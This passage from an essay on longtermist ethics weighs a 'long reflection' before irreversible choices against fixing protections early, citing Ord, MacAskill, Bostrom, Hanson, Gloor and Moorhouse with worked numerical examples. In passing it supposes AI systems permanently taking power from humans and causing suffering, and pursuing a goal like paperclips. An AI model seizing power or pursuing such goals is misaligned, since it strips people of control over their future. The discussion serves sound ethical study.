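Some writers who reject utopianism go to the other extreme and reject any overall aim. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly later echoed in his "protopianism". On this view, people should find the most urgent problems and solve them one at a time. MacAskill sees much in its favour, but he doubts that it would work when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, arrives. People would face many enormous problems at once and would need some way to rank them.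 For instance, they would have to decide whether to speed AI up so that it could cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and cooperation. Dealing with whatever seemed most urgent might lead them to take quick gains that made the long-term future worse.

To say what a good intermediate state would contain, MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. By analogy, societal primary goods are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is

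- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A society also has to be able to change direction. MacAskill would therefore keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He would also make these arrangements hard to overturn, so even keeping options open requires some protection.

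Some items on the list are less neutral than they look. Someone whose priority is preventing suffering might not want greater technological capability, because it would also let people cause suffering on a larger scale. A society could also have everything on the list and still be bad at moral reflection. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill worries about AI advisers that subtly reinforce their users' existing political or ethical views. He would prefer advisers that help people think through a moral dilemma without promoting a particular theory.

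### What waiting would cost

The fifth premise is the easiest to put into numbers. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of people it could support at any one time is then

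10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each simulated person lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer a second. For readers who doubted that computers could host people, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, and it was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, even though numbers like these seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. His definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits what life from Earth could become, so it would include a sufficiently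 bad permanent commitment.

Ord measures the loss from delay as a share of what humanity could ever achieve. Galaxies recede beyond our reach each year, but he estimates that the annual loss is only about one part in five billion. At that rate, the delays he and MacAskill have mentioned would reduce that potential very little.

| Length of delay | Where it comes from | Share of humanity's potential lost |
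|---|---|---:|
| 500 years | One reading of Ord's "centuries (or more)" | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill | 0.0002% |
| 1,000,000 years | MacAskill, in another interview | 0.02% |

Suppose people's present ideas about what to do with the universe have a 50 per cent chance of achieving everything worthwhile and would otherwise achieve nothing. If 10,000 years of reflection raised the chance to 51 per cent, the expected value of the future would rise by 2 per cent, while the delay would reduce it by 0.0002 per cent. Raising the chance by just one in a million would be enough to offset the loss from the delay.

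This calculation omits the risk of catastrophe during the delay. If committing at once would end that risk, then even a risk of two in a million a year would cancel the whole gain from waiting over 10,000 years. At one in ten thousand a year, humanity would have about a 63 per cent chance of never finishing the reflection. Delay therefore risks little only for a civilisation that is already extremely safe, which strongly supports Ord's choice to put existential security first.

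The calculation also gives later benefits the same weight as earlier ones. With a discount rate of even 1 per cent a year, delaying a benefit by 500 years would reduce its value by more than 99 per cent. Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that economists have good reasons to discount money, which can earn interest and tends to be worth less to richer people, but that those reasons don't apply to value itself. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when benefits to others arrive. Anyone who still thinks later lives matter less simply because they are later should reject the fifth premise.

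### The cost to people alive now

If we count everyone who might ever live, the people alive today are a tiny share of the total. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will come to exist, and failing to create extra happy people is no loss. On this view, how bad extinction would be depends on what those people lose. In 2003 Bostrom estimated this loss at an average of 40 years of life for each of about six billion people. That would be a terrible disaster, but he thought it comparable in scale to continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would have to compete with other good causes.

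The position changes if some people alive now could live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, perhaps because researchers find a way to halt ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. These people would gain enormously, but only if the technology arrived before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

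The two views can differ hugely on how much a delay must reduce risk to be justified. Suppose a coming treatment for ageing would give people extremely long and good lives, and 1 per cent of the people alive now die each year. If the treatment were delayed by ten years, roughly a tenth of the people alive now would die before they could receive it. A person-affecting utilitarian should accept the delay only if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about ten percentage points. On Ord's figure for the annual loss, a total utilitarian could accept it for a reduction of about two in a billion.

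How much a long reflection would harm people alive now depends on what they would have to put off. Leaving other star systems alone for a few centuries would not harm someone with cancer. MacAskill imagines that people will have dealt with poverty and other particularly bad present-day problems before the reflection starts. Most of the harm to people alive now would come earlier, if governments had to slow down medicine or AI to make the world safe. But Ord would also have people reflect before making major changes to human biology, so some people who wanted those changes for themselves might die waiting.

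### Reaching a long reflection and keeping it going

Ord's first two phases may be harder to separate than his plan requires. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that nobody could virtually eliminate existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space, the same decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach or sustain a long reflection. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Stocker suggests that it might require a global government, with authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own interests.

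Ord had already tried to avoid this. He accepts that the world needs stronger international institutions, but he thinks a single world state could increase existential risk, through totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that it would be better to have only the binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules might still be hard to undo, but people could make the few commitments that safety required and put off the others. The objection therefore counts more against a sharp division into phases than against waiting.

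Hanson has a deeper objection. People's small choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that nobody could reverse at a reasonable cost. No one voted to build cities around the car, for example, but rebuilding them all would now be enormously expensive. An authority would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely to prevent every such change for centuries than to prevent nuclear war. Hanson thinks it would be a world government, even if its founders called it something else.

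He also thinks that the people living under it would get used to a static world of discussion, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might go on forever. Stocker likewise asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. If an endless reflection would waste everything that was supposed to follow it, even a 1 per cent chance of one would mean an expected loss 5,000 times as large as the loss from the 10,000-year delay in the table.

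In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that any central power able to protect a long reflection could also impose its own values permanently. MacAskill would like rules to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others. Hanson expects values to converge much faster if a central body has the power to regulate competition than if competition is left unregulated.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant argues that even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI or unrestricted competition among software copies of human minds, the subject of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that he would prefer the unrestricted competition to an endless reflection, and doubts that a reflection would lead to better rules for such a world. They therefore disagree partly about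 which futures are worth having, and better institutions would not settle that disagreement.

Another reply in the same discussion is that people can live in a static society, since most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very slowly. This reply seems weaker because those societies mostly lacked the means to change quickly, while a society in a long reflection would have the means and would have to keep stopping its members from using them.

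Hanson does allow that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important steps. Much of what Ord wants could fit within that exception. A treaty banning interstellar settlement for a century would need far less supervision than a halt to all irreversible change, though the countries that signed it would have to accept that society would change a great deal in the meantime.

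### Whether people would think better

A long reflection could also make people worse at reasoning. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that war, trade and engineering reward people who see the world accurately and punish those who don't. Under a long reflection there would be little war, no expansion into space and perhaps little economic growth, so ideas would spread because they were enjoyable, flattered those who held them, or made dissenters afraid to speak. In an economy that wasn't growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have a strong motive to argue that they morally deserved a larger share.

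The essay's main evidence is a comparison of universities with businesses. It claims academics are more prone to conformity because their careers depend on what their colleagues think of them, whereas a firm that ignores reality loses money. The worry is plausible, but the comparison is loose, and plenty of profitable firms have had conformist cultures. The essay also grants that it isn't clear whether the long reflection would forbid economic growth.

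MacAskill had already made some of these points in *What We Owe the Future*, which the essay quotes. He wants cultural diversity, political experiments and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving to them. The essay objects that this conflicts with his limits on population. The most attractive countries might have to close their borders to avoid becoming too powerful, and migration would then reveal much less about people's preferences.

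It proposes that people reflect while they grow richer and settle the galaxies, instead of beforehand. This would keep the discipline of dealing with the physical world, but the first settlers might permanently decide who owned the stars before anyone had worked out who should own them. Allowing growth and competition, and forbidding only the few steps that nobody could reverse, would avoid the worst of both problems.

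Safety could also affect what people came to value. A commenter on the essay points out that many committed altruists are responding to a world that seems desperate. If people had already dealt with its worst problems, fewer of them might build their lives around helping others. The commenter doesn't think this would be good or bad in itself, but it means the conditions of the reflection could influence its conclusions.

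### Who would do the reflecting

Ord writes about what "we" would do, as if humanity were a single agent. *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" would be in practice. The Renaissance seems to have been the work of a small number of artists and thinkers, and most people had no say in it. A long reflection might likewise be carried out by the few people who chose to take part, and they might come to believe that anyone who disagreed with them hadn't reflected enough.

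Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, makes a related complaint about MacAskill. He accepts that MacAskill means well and wants a plurality of values to survive, but thinks that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. MacAskill wants people to be open-minded and morally exploratory, but Schliesser argues that accepting deep moral disagreement would mean also tolerating people who are closed-minded and want no moral experiments. He expects such people to resist if others press ahead with plans they find repugnant.

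MacAskill's partial answer is that the long reflection might end in compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. This would help people who disagreed about what kind of future to aim for, but it would do less for those who objected to the reflection itself, perhaps because they already followed a religion's teaching on how to live. They would have to wait for the result of an inquiry they thought unnecessary, and the only way to respect them would be to leave them free to live as they chose in the meantime.

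### Buying time

A participant in the EA Forum discussion of Hanson's article argues that the conclusions of Ord's reflection might come too late to matter, because the reflection would take centuries and people will probably settle the most important questions about AGI within a century or two. If so, the first task is to gain time.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which urged developers to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols and work with policymakers on governance. No leading developer paused in response.

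Safety protocols and governance are not moral philosophy, and a pause of six months, or even a few years, would not amount to a long reflection. A pause could still be worthwhile, because a few years might be enough to learn something about whether machines can suffer. But developers would have to spend some of that time on such questions, and their competitors would have to pause too.

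## The case for fixing protections early

Some people want to make certain protections permanent now because they doubt that later people will choose as well as a long reflection requires. The option to prevent a grave harm later is worth little if the people who inherit that option don't care about the harm or can't agree to stop it. Such people are most likely to be in charge in the futures where the harm is greatest.

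### A dispute about extinction

The argument comes from a dispute about how important it is to prevent human extinction. Someone who puts suffering first may fear that a humanity spread across the galaxies would bring far more misery than an empty universe. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, MacAskill gave a reason to keep humanity going even if we are unsure about this: survivors can always let themselves go extinct later, or at least reduce their numbers, but nobody can reverse extinction.

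*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis, breaks a similar argument by Bostrom into its premises. Rozendal accepts that we are uncertain about our ultimate aims and that extinction is mostly irreversible, but argues that the option to change course has value only if future people could use it and would want to if their future looked bad. People that capable and altruistic would rarely have let things get so bad that extinction was the best remedy. There could be exceptions, such as a small group of altruists who could end humanity but could not improve its prospects in any other way.

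Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, favour preventing extinction, but mostly for reasons other than option value. They argue that later people would avoid a bad settlement of space only if they had good values, understood what settlement would be like, were willing to turn down large profits, and could stop every group that wanted to go anyway. People who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly humanely even if they went ahead. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back. In one of their models, the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and the option not to settle space added only 0.07.

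Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, objects that leaving moral philosophy to our descendants ensures that people will act on a suffering-first view "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If careful altruists end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return rather than from decisions made after years of thought.

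DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) describes two ways this could happen. People might settle distant stars before reflecting enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause suffering in pursuit of their own goals.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post that collects several of these passages, questions whether a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect and agree to stop. It recommends putting some effort now into preventing the worst outcomes that could follow if humanity survives. Neither the post nor Gloor recommends making extinction more likely.

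### The correlation between need and incapacity

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose we think it equally likely that, on full reflection, we would give priority to preventing bad things or hold a balanced view that also values creating good things. Separately, the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent actors or to good actors, who have exactly the values we would reach on reflection. The table gives the value of settling space in each case, compared with 0 for staying on Earth.

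| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Priority to preventing bad things** | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
| **Balanced view** | −5 | 100 |

If everyone settled space regardless, the average would be −3.75. If the good actors can hold back, the average rises to −1.25, so their option to do so is worth 2.5. The loss of 100 remains because the actors who would cause it don't want to prevent it.

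The same cause can make a protection more necessary and less likely to be adopted. A society that cares little about what its machines feel is more likely to build miserable ones and less likely to ban them. This affects the earlier example of the ban on conscious machines, in which fixing the ban at once was worth 5 and leaving the matter open was worth 12 if a well-informed government with the same aims could act later. Suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance of such a government, and otherwise nobody imposes a ban. If that chance is the same whatever the machines' lives are like, leaving the matter open is worth 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, still better than 5.

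Now suppose the chance is 40 per cent if the machines are miserable and 90 per cent if they have good lives. Overall it is still (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 60 per cent. But a later ban is useful only if the machines are miserable, so leaving the matter open is worth 0.6 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.8, and the government should fix the ban now. Whether to wait therefore depends on how wise later people will be in the cases where the protection would matter, rather than on how wise they will be on average.

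### What carries over to permanent protections

One reader complained that the 2023 post's title would make people remember it as an argument against keeping options open in general. The complaint is fair, because the post is about one very unusual option, and only some of its reasoning applies to a permanent ban.

The claim that an option is worth no more than what later people will do with it applies to any decision we leave to them, including whether to ban a cruel practice.

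Whether bad futures lack people who would put things right depends on the cause of the harm. Factory farming continues even though many people know that the animals suffer, because meat is cheap and the animals have no say. Waiting for better information would not solve a problem like that. But when well-meaning people do harm out of ignorance, they may stop once they understand it. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible.

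The extinction argument also relies on the option being very hard to use, because choosing to end humanity would take almost superhuman altruism and coordination. Passing a decent law takes less, and even societies with terrible faults have outlawed slavery and child labour. In many futures, people may be too selfish or divided to end their civilisation for moral reasons but could still pass such a law. Waiting is worth more in these futures than the extinction argument implies.

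Unlike extinction, a protection has to be enforced. Rulers indifferent enough to need a ban are the ones most likely to repeal or ignore it, so the correlation that weakens the case for waiting also weakens the case for protection. An early protection may have to work by preventing such rulers from coming to power or from getting the means to do harm. DiGiovanni's main example is to avoid training AI systems with goals that would lead them to create suffering, before any system can make its goals permanent.

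Strong enforcement has its own dangers. Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another. An authority that could enforce a ban forever might also enforce something much worse. Hanson had the same worry about any power strong enough to protect a long reflection.

Finally, the extinction argument doesn't show that a protection should be permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many actions can greatly influence the long-term future without changing the risk of existential catastrophe. A permanent ban might do this, but so might a better institution or a change in public attitudes that later people could still reverse. To justify permanence, one also has to show that people would misuse the freedom to repeal the ban.

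### The worst options stay open too

Leaving a matter open means it could still be settled in the worst ways. A commenter on the 2023 post calls this "option disvalue" and gives the example of humanity losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. Rozendal makes the related point that if a few altruists could end humanity to avert a terrible future, a few ambitious people could also end it when the future looked excellent.

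Quasi-option value is never negative if later people share our aims, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that more options can do harm if later people have worse values or judgment than we do. Suppose a later government wants obedient workers. It permits conscious machines if they would be miserable but compliant, and bans them if they would have good lives and demand rights. With the earlier figures, leaving the decision to this government is worth 0.4 × −30 = −12, compared with 5 for making the ban permanent now.

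Such a perverse pattern is probably rare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents are much more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want the opposite. But indifference alone can cause enormous suffering, as it does in factory farming.

More reflection would not help if those reflecting began with the wrong aims. Another commenter imagines AI systems bent on turning the universe into paperclips that first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The commenter also distrusts reflective humans, because many people value retribution or would risk enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness.

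This complaint differs from the worry that later people will be careless or powerless. Later people who reject the commenter's priorities after careful thought might be right. Almost anyone has a reason to guard against successors who can't think clearly or don't care about others, but guarding against successors who have thought well and disagree is much harder to defend, because it imposes one side's view in an unsettled dispute.

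### Prohibitions and ideals

Fixing a prohibition early is easier to defend than fixing an ideal of the best society. DiGiovanni observes that severe suffering should be prevented under most moral views, but that these views differ on what is positively good. Some people would fill the universe with bliss, and others care more about knowledge, freedom or the worship of God. Whoever is right, a ban on creating minds in order to torture them will probably still look sensible, but an ideal based on any one of these values could look like a disaster to people who hold the others.

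An ideal can also go wrong in more ways than a ban on one well-defined cruelty can. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that a truly utopian future needs many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering needs few. Suppose an ideal society must have ten features, and its founders have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Their chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

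A failed attempt at an ideal can be worse than no attempt. Gloor considers an AI system whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible. If its designers misunderstood happiness, it might create vast numbers of minds in conditions that made some of them suffer. A system with an unrelated goal would have less reason to create minds.

Prohibitions also usually leave later people more choice than a binding plan for the ideal society, which rules out every other society. A ban on torture, for example, rules out only one kind of act. But how much choice a rule leaves depends on what it covers, not how it is phrased. "No society may permit any unhappiness" is phrased as a prohibition, yet it is as demanding as any plan for an ideal society.

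People who put suffering first also think it more important to avoid a terrible future than to secure a wonderful one. Gloor thinks many moral views outside the utilitarian tradition would lean the same way, since they treat doing harm as worse than failing to create good. A total utilitarian can reject this and regard losing a galaxy of happy lives as at least as bad as a galaxy of misery. The greater agreement about suffering would still give the utilitarian some reason to fix prohibitions before ideals, but less reason to accept a prohibition that prevented many happy lives.

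### When the prohibition is a mistake

We can test the asymmetry on a permanent ban on settling space, using the figures in the table. If everyone obeys the ban, its value is 0 in every case, slightly better than the −1.25 from leaving the matter open. But if good actors are in charge and the balanced view is right, the ban forgoes 100, a loss as large as the worst harm it could have prevented. Raising the chance of good actors from 50 to 52 per cent would make leaving the matter open worth 0.8, and the ban would become the worse choice.

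The ban could also be a mistake for people who care only about preventing harm, because the universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve if they reached it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the effect using what they call "wild guesses". They put the chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about at 20 per cent, and assume that a quarter of altruistic effort would then go to reducing existing harm. They also assume that future people devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to directly opposed ones. On these assumptions, humans who settled space would prevent up to twice as much harm as they deliberately caused. If the ratio were 10 to 1, they would cause more than they prevented. Nobody knows the true ratio, so people who want only to prevent harm can't be sure whether to support a ban.

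A narrower rule does much better. Suppose people could settle space but could not create miserable minds there, and that this prevented nine-tenths of the harm in the two cases with indifferent actors while reducing the gain of 100 to 90. The average would be

(−10 − 0.5 + 0 + 90) ÷ 4 ≈ 20.

This is far better than a complete ban or no rule. If the rule turned out to be unnecessary, the loss would be 10 instead of 100. Gloor recommends something similar for a future that is good in most respects but contains one serious source of suffering. Almost every moral view would support removing that source, but few would support removing all the happiness along with it.

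The result depends on enforcement. If indifferent actors ignored the narrow rule, it would restrain only those who didn't need it, and the average would be (−100 − 5 + 0 + 90) ÷ 4 = −3.75, which is worse than having no rule.

Even a mistaken protection might be worth having, because a lock-in can be bad in itself and still prevent a worse outcome, as the 2023 post's author notes in reply to a comment. But people who want to make their own rules permanent have an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of the alternative, so they should have to show that it is both likely and worse than the lock-in.

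### Where waiting keeps its value

Gloor accepts that option value has some worth. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after people had completed a long reflection, and he grants that they would be better able to reduce it if earlier generations had left them room to act.

He also thinks our descendants' knowledge could change which dangers seem greatest. He expects more suffering to come from what humans do in space than from what they fail to do, but discoveries about infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value) or anthropics (what we can infer from our own existence) might reverse this. A ban based on today's estimate would then hinder efforts to prevent suffering.

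His remaining concession is that people's values would probably affect the kind of future they live in. Suppose many people conclude, after long reflection, that creating happy lives is extremely important. They would probably then make a future with a great deal of happiness, which would be better by their standards than it seems to us while we are still undecided. The option to continue would then be worth more than an estimate based on our present uncertainty suggests.

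Gloor doubts that a credence of between 1 and 20 per cent in views that emphasise creating good futures would make preventing extinction a top priority, but he thinks option value becomes highly relevant once the credence is reasonably large. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that option value depends on what we are uncertain about. If we trust later people's motives but don't know which moral view is right, letting them decide has a lot of option value, because they may well work it out. If our main worry is that they won't be altruistic, letting them decide has none. Someone could therefore reasonably leave a difficult question about the value of happy lives to later people and still want an early ban on a cruelty that those people might find profitable.

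### Whether early protectors would choose better

People who distrust their successors may be just as mistaken themselves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that moral values have kept changing, yet people at each stage have tended to see their own as obviously correct. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it, but if it had taken effect and lasted, it would have been an early protection for slaveholders against later generations' moral learning.

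A rule against suffering could also go wrong by defining suffering too narrowly. Gloor worries that people might build an AI system around a definition that left out beings they would later care about, such as digital minds resembling those of insects. The system might create these minds in vast numbers while protecting every being its definition covers. He thinks it very important that early AI designs not try to specify human values fully. He favours keeping the systems open to correction, and perhaps starting with a limited one to make the world more stable and give people more time.

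A guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further. It argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in current values. If such systems reasoned well, they might correct mistakes made by people who fixed protections early. But these systems too would be less likely to exist where they were most needed, because careless or power-hungry developers would be less inclined to build them.

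Reflection also seems to need some fixed commitments. Gloor observes that anyone who plans to revise their values has to decide in advance which questions are open. He suggests that a person might reasonably keep altruism as a fixed part of their identity while reconsidering which beings matter. Similarly, a society might rule out a few cruelties and leave the rest of ethics open.

A permanent rule matters only if later people want to break it, and they might want to because they have become worse than its founders or because they have become wiser. Wiser people might repeal a ban on all conscious machines because they had learned how to give such machines good lives. It is much harder to think of a good reason to repeal a ban on creating minds to torture them. The supporters of the 1861 amendment may have found it just as hard to imagine being wrong, but abolitionists and enslaved people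 were already telling them why they were wrong.

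## The case for binding agreements made under shared ignorance

People who want to keep options open and people who want to fix protections early disagree about who will decide later, and how well. Both accept that knowledge helps people with good aims. But in a March 2026 paper for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse argued that some gains are available only while nobody knows how things will turn out, so people who wait to find out will lose them, however wise they become.

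### Insurance

One of two people will end up with 100 units of wealth and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Both are risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. Moorhouse represents this by setting each person's utility, or the value of their wealth to them, equal to the square root of that wealth. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 5) = 7.5.

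If they agree to share equally, each gets 62.5 whatever happens, with a utility of about 7.91. Both are better off, even though neither expects to be richer, since 62.5 is the average of 100 and 25. Once they know who is lucky, that person would lose 37.5 units by sharing and has no reason to agree. Moorhouse shows that such a deal is available whenever risk-averse people face risks that don't rise and fall perfectly together.

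He thinks the same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. People don't yet know who would come out of it ahead, how much wealth there would be, or which moral views would look correct afterwards. He considers a kind of deal for each of these unknowns.

### Shares of future resources

In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take nearly everything. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries think they are equally likely to win.

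He assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so the utility of *r* units is log₁₀(*r*). Going from 10 units to 100 is then worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The expected utility of the gamble is

(0.5 × log₁₀ 10,000) + (0.5 × log₁₀ 1) = (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0) = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, so each country values the gamble the same as a sure 100. Both countries would prefer any split that gives each more than 100 to the gamble, such as an even split of 5,000 each. Matching the gamble's value for both takes 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over.

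If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its gamble is worth a sure 10^(4*p*) units, and China's is worth 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The United States will accept an even split only if 10^(4*p*) is no more than 5,000, so *p* must be at most about 0.92. China will accept only if *p* is at least about 0.08. Outside that range, the favourite would prefer the gamble to an even split, though it might accept a split that gives it more than half.

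| Chance that the US wins | Sure amount the US would need | Sure amount China would need | Surplus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.70 | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus is largest at even odds. Moorhouse proves that waiting doesn't raise the surplus on average, even when one country is already ahead and waiting could bring the odds closer to even. If both countries reason well from the same evidence, they can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted for it. And the surplus falls by more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even.

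For example, if the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the surplus is 8,409. Suppose next year's news is equally likely to raise that chance to 95 per cent or lower it to 65 per cent. The surplus will then be 3,689 or 9,577, an average of only 6,633.

The favourite may still want to hold out. If the two countries always divided the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing now, but it would value the prospect of signing next year as much as a sure 6,503. China would value that prospect at only 2,981. These amounts add up to 9,484, which is less than the total surplus from signing now, so China can offer the United States enough to sign now and still come out ahead.

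### How much depends on the assumptions

Moorhouse concludes that an earlier agreement is always better, other things being equal, but his figures suggest that a short delay does little harm. When the odds move from 50 to 70 per cent, less than 5 per cent of the surplus is lost. Most of the loss comes once one side is far ahead. Countries near even odds could therefore spend some time on the terms, unless a sudden breakthrough might settle the race before they finished.

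The gain also depends on risk aversion. A country that valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from an even split. Leaders who want supremacy for its own sake might prefer to gamble.

Shared ignorance helps only if both sides recognise it, and rivals do not always agree on the odds. If each country thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both.

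### The size of the total

The second kind of deal doesn't require anyone to be uncertain about their share. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if a vast new resource, such as the right to capture the Sun's energy, comes up for private sale, and 10 units if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average result, while Bob has the same logarithmic utility as the two countries.

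Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and Annie agrees to give him 8 if it is small. Annie then has 130 or 2, an average of 66 instead of 55. Bob has 70 or 18, which he values as much as a certain 35.5 units, up from 31.6 without the agreement. His average falls from 55 to 44, but he gladly accepts this in exchange for protection against the worse outcome.

People can also make such deals because their money would do more good in some circumstances than in others. For instance, philanthropists who worry about rapid AI progress could buy options on shares in AI companies. The options would pay most when progress was fastest, which is also when the money would be most useful.

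### Which moral view proves correct

Moorhouse's third kind of deal depends on what people learn about ethics. Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the total utilitarian view of value is correct. If it is, Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way.

Without a deal, Ava's expected impact is (0.1 × 100 × 50) + (0.9 × 50) = 545. Ben then promises her all 50 of his units if the total view is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected impact rises to (0.1 × 100 × 100) + (0.9 × 44) = 1,039.6, and Ben's average holding rises from 50 to 50.4.

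Ava can't do much better than double her impact by trading only with Ben, because he has only 50 units to sell. In a large market of people like Ben, she could multiply her expected impact by about nine by staking everything on the total view, but she would have nothing if that view were wrong. The multiplier can't exceed ten, the inverse of the 10 per cent probability, no matter how much good she thinks a unit could do.

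The parties need an arbiter to decide which view has won. Moorhouse suggests that they choose an AI system, agree in advance on the question and the date, and require the system to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The system could also declare the question unsettled and cancel the deal. He argues that such deals would tend to shift resources towards people who act on the correct moral view. That follows only if the arbiter is reliable. If it repeated its developers' prejudices, the deals would give more power to people who shared those prejudices.

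These deals bind people to a payment but not to a moral view. Ava and Ben can keep learning about ethics, and the deal is useful to them only because they expect someone to learn more.

### When information does harm

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who trade claims to corn but can't change how much corn there will be. If an outsider could announce the outcome before they traded, risk-averse people would pay the outsider to keep quiet, because once the outcome was known they could no longer insure against it. Economists now call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Drèze with the idea. Hatchondo also mentions a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent of those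 interviewed declined a free genetic test, partly because they might lose their health insurance.

This is consistent with the result that quasi-option value is never negative, because that result applies to a single government, which can always ignore what it learns. An even split needs the consent of two countries, and a country that knows it will win has no reason to consent.

If the United States and China learn who will win before they can sign an agreement, each faces the original gamble, which is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. If they sign first, each gets 5,000 units, so the early news leaves each worse off by the equivalent of 4,900 guaranteed units. The same news does no harm if it arrives after they have signed an agreement that both will keep. Hatchondo quotes Marshall making this point about insurance, that news is harmful when it arrives before people can insure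 against it.

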